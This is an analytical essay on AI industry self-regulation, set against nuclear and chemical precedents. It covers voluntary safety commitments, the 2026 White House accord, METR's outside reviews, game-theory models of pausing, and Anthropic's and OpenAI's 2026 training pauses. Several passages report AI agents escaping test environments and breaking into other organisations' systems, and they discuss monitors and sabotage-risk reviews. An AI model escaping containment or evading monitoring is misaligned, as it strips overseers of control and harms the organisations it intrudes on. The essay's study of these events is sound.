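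The Deepwater Horizon inquiry concluded that self-policing is an important supplement to government but cannot replace it, and gave two examples of what happens when officials forget this. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had badly misjudged the housing market. Power companies also adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and federal regulators stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The inquiry chose these cases to illustrate its conclusion, so they don't show how often voluntary schemes fail.

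### Watching companies and threatening them

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which of those that promised to police themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

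The first finding suggests that law and norms complement each other here, since a promise achieved more where official scrutiny was heavier. The second may mean that a threat spoils a company's willingness to regulate itself, or that companies that promise only under threat were never very willing. Either way, a pledge made to escape an imminent penalty deserves less trust than an unprompted one. Short and Toffel still say that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

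*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, is the best-known evidence that a penalty can damage a norm. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine twelve weeks later. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have decided they were now paying for the service.

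Bowles and Polanía-Reyes propose four ways incentives can weaken public spirit. An incentive can reveal what the person imposing it thinks of you. It can make a moral situation look like a commercial one, which fits the day-care case, or make people feel controlled. Over time it can also change what they learn to value. These mechanisms help explain why a fine sometimes strengthens good conduct, as with the Colombian villagers in their review, because people can also learn from a penalty what their community expects of them.

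AI companies could also come to treat fines as prices. California's fines are so small that a company that thought only about money would find some violations cheap. But the day-care centres charged parents quietly, whereas a state attorney general has to sue, and a public finding that a company broke a safety law could embarrass it far more than the payment. The greater danger is probably inside the companies, where safety staff might replace judgement with a checklist. The nuclear institute saw this risk and discouraged its inspectors from ticking boxes.

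A law can also fail because it is too far from what people already do. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, model a society where people prefer to behave like those they deal with and the authorities rely partly on informers. People who obey the law have a reason to report a partner who breaks it, because enforcement brings the partner's behaviour closer to their own. If a new law bans something that most people do, few people are left to report it, so the risk of detection falls and even more people break the law. In the model, legislators can do better by tightening the rules gradually and letting norms adjust.

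On this account, California's approach has some merit, since SB 53 mostly required what the leading developers already claimed to do. But the model is about large numbers of people who meet at random, while frontier AI has a handful of companies that an official could visit. The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, so it doesn't have to wait for an employee to come forward. A regulator with similar access could enforce a demanding law even if most people in the industry disliked it.

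### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

King later summarised this research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concluding that effective programmes draw on coercive pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and need impartial checks on compliance. The nuclear industry's programme also had few members, who shared a fear of a single accident.

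Frontier AI has fewer leading developers than the 26 utilities whose chief executives fitted into one room, so their leaders could easily meet. A small group still has trouble with outsiders, as the nuclear institute is finding, and an AI group would have to deal with new entrants and with developers in China. Antitrust law is another obstacle because, as King and Lenox note, it often restricts the penalties that members of a trade association can impose on each other.

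It is less clear that AI developers share a reputation. A catastrophe caused by one company's model might bring severe restrictions on all of them, which would give each a reason to care about the others' precautions. But Taylor and Wolak point out that banks did not face the same collective danger as nuclear utilities, because people regarded finance as essential and would not let the whole industry close. Governments that see AI as vital to their economies and security may treat it more like banking. Nuclear utilities also mostly did not compete for each other's customers, whereas one AI developer's scandal can increase another's sales.

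King and Lenox observe that a trade association can work on public perceptions of a problem instead of the problem itself. Chemical companies had this option because pollution hurt them mainly through public opinion, whereas fishermen who overfish run out of fish. A shared reputation could likewise encourage AI developers to improve their image instead of their conduct.

Frontier AI falls furthest short on observable conduct. A law required every large plant to report its emissions, including plants outside the Responsible Care programme, and only because of this could researchers show that the programme was not reducing pollution. AI has no comparable public record of dangerous lapses, and the new state laws will do little to create one before Illinois's audits begin in 2028. An industry body could send in peer inspectors before then, as the utilities did, but a developer may be much more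 reluctant to show a rival how it trains and protects its models than a utility was to open its control room.

Regulators have only just gained a credible sanction against AI developers. The EU's AI Office can now order a frontier model off the market, much as the NRC can order a reactor to shut down. It has not yet used this power, and the American state laws give no official an equivalent. The leading developers made their best-known safety promises between 2023 and 2025, before any of these laws could be enforced against them.

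## Do AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight safety promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. No American statute on frontier AI existed at the time and there was no penalty for breaking the promises, so they are a fairly good test of what a public pledge achieves by itself.

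The companies promised to attack their own models in search of flaws ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In the July text, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so every product the companies already sold was exempt. In the September text, those promises applied to any model more powerful than a company's own best model.

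### Sixteen companies, thirty questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, drawn from the wording of the eight commitments. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 answers. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

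OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average was 52%, according to the published abstract. The companies did worst at securing model weights, where Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. One version of the paper also gives 22.9% for this commitment, but that figure cannot be right. The commitment had three indicators and no company met more than two, so the five companies that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

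One of the 30 indicators is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse. To get the point, a company's documents had to identify such a team and show that it had either adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had built safety assessments into their pre-launch steps and authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. The other 14 companies failed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall.

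The indicator measures whether a company has published evidence of keeping its promise, not whether it kept it. A company whose safety team can stop any launch would score 0 if nobody had ever stated this publicly. Another company would score 1 for publishing a page about its safety team's authority, even if it then overruled the team at every launch.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero means they found no adequate document. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Secrecy about how they protect model weights is also partly defensible, since a detailed account could help a thief. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect. The 17% average therefore doesn't show that most companies left their models unguarded. But at least one company had published enough to meet each of the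 three indicators, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies without products that generate them passed automatically. The average among the eight companies with such products was 84%.

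For a few indicators, keeping the commitment nearly always means disclosing it. A reward for reporting flaws attracts nobody if the company keeps it secret, so a lack of public evidence probably means the company did little. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they also do to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models directly. A journalist at MIT Technology Review who questioned the seven original signatories in 2024 found a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues report that six replied, and that there was more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of sharing information or helping outsiders report problems.

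Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This is the reverse of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, whose members were dirtier than the firms that stayed out. Forum members may score higher because they push each other to behave better, or because the Forum recruits the companies with the most to publish, for whom the White House had largely written the commitments. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show whether a pledge led any company to do something it would not have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have changed, which would make that question easier to investigate.

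### Seoul and the report cards

Sixteen companies, including many of the same ones, made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. These promises were easier to check because one had a deadline. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define when a severe risk would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

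METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. These included all the leading American developers, but not Mistral in France or Zhipu in China. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only a draft by the February deadline. It said it would produce a revised version within three months, but took six.

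Following a framework is harder than publishing one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish its model card, which describes the model's tests and limits. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, as Time reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google said it was honouring them, and told Time it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute, though only after the release. It had labelled the March version "experimental". It is unclear from the Seoul text whether an experimental model used by millions of people counts as deployed, so Google could defend its conduct without admitting a breach.

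Two regular report cards track the companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which involves some of the researchers behind the White House study, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and what happens once people use it. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which probably explains part of the fall. Even so, the scores show no clear upward trend.

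For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts judges companies' safety work rather than counting documents. The panel grades each company in several areas, using public material and the company's answers to a survey. Anthropic's overall grade rose from C in the first edition, in December 2024, to C+ in December 2025, while OpenAI's rose from D+ to C+. No company got more than a D in December 2025 for "existential safety", meaning its plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and another panel might have marked less severely. Such a general bias would affect the level of the grades more than the trend, which is slightly upward.

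The two indices can disagree because they measure different things. Anthropic had the best overall safety grade, but most frontier developers ranked in the middle of the transparency index, far below IBM. A company could raise its transparency score by describing its training data, even if this didn't make any model safer. It could also improve its security without publishing anything.

### The accord of September 2026

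On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a new set of promises with President Trump at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but the version Trump posted online was titled White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

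The companies were under some pressure to sign an accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links its language to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

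Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, a signatory, also wrote the first draft of the accord. According to reports collected in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and circulated a text before the meeting, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped him gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

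Whether a company signed the accord is a poor guide to its record. Microsoft scored 73% in the White House study, above Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%), and xAI was joint last in the 2025 transparency index. Six signatures are too few to support a general conclusion, but buyers and voters who treat the accord as a mark of quality could easily be misled, as they could by a chemical company's membership of Responsible Care.

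The accord asks for what it calls four layers of controls and audits, but it originally set no dates. At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed on some dates, which the White House published that evening.

| What the accord asks for | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it getting into other systems | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
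| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, because in January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company without one will have trouble explaining why. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meetings, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external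 auditor*. The minimum standards are described as internal, which suggests that each company will write its own.

Illinois's audit law defines an auditor's independence and makes the company publish a version of the report. The accord, as reported, does neither, so a company could hire an auditor, receive a damning report and show it only to its directors. That might still do some good, since directors who had read it would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the problems.

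Several of the promises were not new. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously committed to them, and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, makes the same point about the internal controls. The 2023 commitments also included red-teaming by outsiders. The accord mainly adds a standing auditor and a board committee that must receive its reports. These additions are meaningful if the companies follow through, because an auditor who reports to the board can bypass managers who would rather not pass on bad news.

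The accord carries no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". It now has an overseer of sorts, a task force known as the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it. The task force began work in October by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

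The FTC's presence may matter more than the warning, because the agency has power over deceptive practices, and a company that publicly promised an independent auditor and never hired one would be a plausible target. On the day of the signing, Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC. Five days later, Trump gave the FTC's chairman a leading role. If the FTC enforced the accord this way, the accord would no longer test whether norms work without law.

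Opinions of the accord differ. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing the technology unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord is intended to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" just after the companies had disclosed hacking by their own models. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because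 the American public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions.

Even those who signed disagreed about what they had done. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as mission accomplished. Pascal makes the standard argument for a law, but Cato's more hopeful reading also has some merit. If six rivals hire auditors at the same time, they could produce a shared idea of what a competent audit involves, which does not exist yet.

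### Who checks?

The most thorough outside checks on a frontier developer so far have come from METR, which has no legal power to demand anything and relies on developers to invite it in. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a report by Anthropic on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or its customers'. METR reviewed both an unredacted copy and a revised one that Anthropic supplied three weeks later. It said publicly that it expected the published version to match the revised one in content, and that it would write again if any differences affected its opinion. This made it hard for Anthropic to publish a different document from the one METR had reviewed. METR did much the same in May with a report on the danger of AI that automates AI research.

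Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in February and March 2026, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, which argued among other things that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, was low. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently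 ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The White House study and the transparency index rely on what companies publish, so they could miss gaps like this. This is only one comparison, at a company that scored 80% in the White House study and let a critic see private evidence. But there isn't much reason to expect that companies that give outsiders no access would do better.

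In the second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A separate METR review said that the August risk report had understated this acceleration. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

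Readers cannot judge which account is better supported, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible and may even be about safety, but it applies to the kind of evidence that matters most as AI begins to speed up AI research. The public will therefore probably have to take more on trust as the stakes rise. The nuclear industry's institute also kept its reports confidential, but a federal regulator backed it, and METR has no similar backing in the United States.

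Outside reviewers also depend on a company's staff being willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was the job.

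The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A frontier developer has secrets worth protecting, some of them dangerous in the wrong hands, and a well-meaning employee can be careless with them. But a company can also easily describe an unwelcome conversation with an evaluator as mishandling information. The effect on colleagues may not depend much on which account is true. A researcher at OpenAI who has seen three people lose their jobs has a reason to say less to METR, even if all three broke the rules. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety.

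California's whistleblower protection may not help such a researcher, because it covers reports to the authorities or to a responsible manager, and METR is neither. The auditors that companies hire under the September accord will have the same difficulty unless the companies tell their staff in writing what they may disclose. A fairly small change in the law could make this voluntary check work better.

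Staff often know about safety problems before outsiders do. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. None of the scoring methods described above would have detected those warnings, because the warnings were in company emails.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

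A critic can reasonably object that checking whether companies keep their promises misses the main problem, which is that they can usually change them. Google and Anthropic have both done so, and neither needed anyone's permission. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge in its 2018 AI principles not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind.

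Rewriting promises also distorts any count of how many were kept. A company that promises ten precautions and carries out seven has kept 70% of its promises. If it deletes the other three from its policy, its score rises to 100% with no change in its conduct. A company that promises twenty precautions and carries out fourteen still scores 70%, though it does twice as much. Compliance scores therefore need a fixed list to measure against, as the White House study had, but even a fixed list goes out of date. A question about watermarks written in 2023 does not help assess whether a model can break out of a test environment in 2026.

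A safety framework that nobody could revise would be worse than one the company can change. Developers wrote the early frameworks before they knew which tests would be informative or which dangers would come first, and some revisions have made the frameworks stricter. But the company itself decides whether the evidence has changed and whether the new promise is good enough, often when the old one has become burdensome. To change a contract, it would need the other side's agreement.

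The White House commitments of 2023 show that a voluntary promise can fade without being withdrawn. The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulation covers substantially the same issues, and California's law now covers only some of them. The administration that obtained the commitments has left office, and its successor has obtained different ones from fewer companies. Wang and colleagues observe that nobody undid the 2023 commitments when the government rescinded its executive order on AI. Microsoft and Amazon made those commitments but did not sign the 2026 accord, so they may still be bound by the old promises, though no official is responsible for asking whether they are.

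## Can one company hold back while its rivals do not?

A developer that stops to make a dangerous model safer loses time, while one that carries on may gain customers, staff and more say over how the technology turns out. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If they are right, a norm of caution should weaken once following it puts a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits that prediction, but several pauses that came later in 2026 fit it less well.

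### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or continue work on a risky model. The first number in each cell of the table is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better for A either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had paused. This can happen even if both sincerely want a pause, because each would be worst off pausing alone.

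Now suppose a law imposes a penalty p on any company that continues. Continuing is then worth 4 − p against a rival that pauses and 1 − p against one that doesn't, so pausing is better in both cases if p is more than 1. This works only if the penalty applies to continuing. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so if the framework contains no promise to pause, the numbers in the table do not change.

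This also explains why a company might ask for a law against its own conduct. The law removes its chance of a payoff of 4, which was unlikely anyway, and raises its payoff from 1 to 3. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers together with government measures "that shift incentives".

A reward for pausing has the same effect as a penalty for continuing, if it is also worth more than 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his version of this the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, but Amodei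 gives no example of a rival that accepted a long delay to help it recruit. He also concedes that a company is best able to improve its rivals' practices when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into both the race to the top and the race to develop AI.

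Developers also face each other more than once, and repetition can partly replace a penalty. Suppose each company pauses development as long as the other always has, and continues it for ever once the other breaks the arrangement. If A breaks it, A gets 4 instead of 3 in the current round, a gain of 1. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Let d be the value A places on the next round relative to the present one. The later losses are worth 2d + 2d² + 2d³ and so on, which adds up to 2d/(1 − d). This is at least as large as the gain of 1 if d is one third or more, so two companies that care even moderately about the future can keep up a pause without any law.

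That result depends on each company being able to see what the other does. If A could continue for two rounds before B noticed, d would have to be at least 0.58. If B could never find out, no pause would hold, however patient the companies were.

The arrangement also depends on the companies expecting a next round. Suppose A values the next round at 60% of this one but thinks there is an even chance that somebody will have won the race by then. The next round is worth only 30% to A, which is below the one third needed to sustain the arrangement. An executive who expects AI to automate AI research soon may well think the last rounds are close. Even patient companies can both continue, because continuing is the best reply for each if it expects the other to do so.

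Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They assume that several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and that only the first matters. Each team has a level of capability and chooses, once, a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds a rival's safe victory, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if losing is as bad as the disaster.

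In this model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can choose 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%.

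Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. This is compatible with the point that a pause has to be visible, because a visible pause shows whether a rival has kept its promise, not how close behind it is. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a company a reason to hurry, but learning that it has kept its promise gives the company a reason to do the same. The model leaves out promise-keeping because its race has only one round. It also assumes only one winner, which fits the present industry poorly because several companies sell frontier models at the same time. That assumption would fit better if automated research soon gave one of them a decisive lead.

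### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy made "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if those were not ready.

Anthropic (2026) gave a mixed account of the policy's first two and a half years when it announced version 3.0. It said the policy had led its staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it switched on in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. But publishing a framework requires little of a company, so competition is no great obstacle to that norm.

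Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued mainly that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, and that if it stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

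Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation, and to safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". On its own, the lack of such security is a reason to keep a promise to pause, since the promise was meant for cases in which a developer could not protect a dangerous model. It becomes a reason to drop the promise only if rivals will build such models regardless, so most of Anthropic's case depends on competition.

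The timing also supports the view that the norm weakened as it became harder to follow. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) noted in its public record of changes to the policy that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. If a model had, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation, which Anthropic might soon have had to meet. The company had not stopped examining the problem, since it was already writing reports on the danger of sabotage by its models.

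*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes what replaced the old commitments. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, including security against theft by state-level attackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry. A public roadmap lists safety goals that are explicitly not binding. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on its released models and any unreleased ones that add significant risk. The report explains why the company decided to proceed.

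Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny that a frank risk report will not. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

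Williams and Freund's argument for honesty is strong against a promise to pause for as long as necessary, because a company that kept it could lose its place in the industry. The argument is weaker against smaller promises, such as a fixed minimum delay or a set amount of safety spending, which Anthropic could have made. Williams and Freund also suggest minimum staffing and a board vote before it deploys the most capable models.

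### What a careless rival permits

Anthropic's promise to pause has always been conditional. The first version of its policy included an exception based on competitors' actions, and later versions broadened it. OpenAI put a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

| Policy | Starting level of safeguards | What a rival's conduct changes |
|---|---|---|
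| Anthropic, September 2023 | High | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | High | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
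| Anthropic, February 2026 | Lower | It will adopt stronger safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |

OpenAI's clause required the company to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival in question. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective company in the industry, but how far it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards depends on the most careless rival. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the April 2025 clause may no longer be current.

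A clause like this resembles the strategy that sustains a pause in the repeated game, where each company holds back for as long as the other does. Two companies can keep strong safeguards indefinitely if both start with them and lower them only in response to each other, but they can also remain at weaker safeguards indefinitely if both start there and wait for the other to improve. Anthropic therefore gave up more with its 2026 policy than it may seem, even though the old version also made the company's conduct depend on its rivals'.

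However, Anthropic added one clause committing it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is similar. That could quickly spread a good filter through the industry, but it would do little to encourage a long pause, which nearly always costs more than continuing.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the first of the two to slow down. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of skill at hacking, and that it was pausing some work and slowing the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*,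 published by OpenAI, attributed the pause to the evidence about Astra and to a breach in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI paused training a second time after a second escape. On 20 September, an AI agent in a closed test environment exploited a weakness in the network's filtering to reach a public chatbot outside. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026), reports that an automatic monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to agents that had probed government websites. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the service through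 which other businesses use OpenAI's models kept running throughout.

On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making models more capable.

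These pauses are evidence against a simple reading of the game, in which no company would ever stop alone. They don't show that competition has no effect, because a company may stop alone when it has little to lose by stopping, or when carrying on has become dangerous for the company itself.

### What did holding back cost?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic is postponing only one training run, and its staff and existing models can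 keep looking for better methods.

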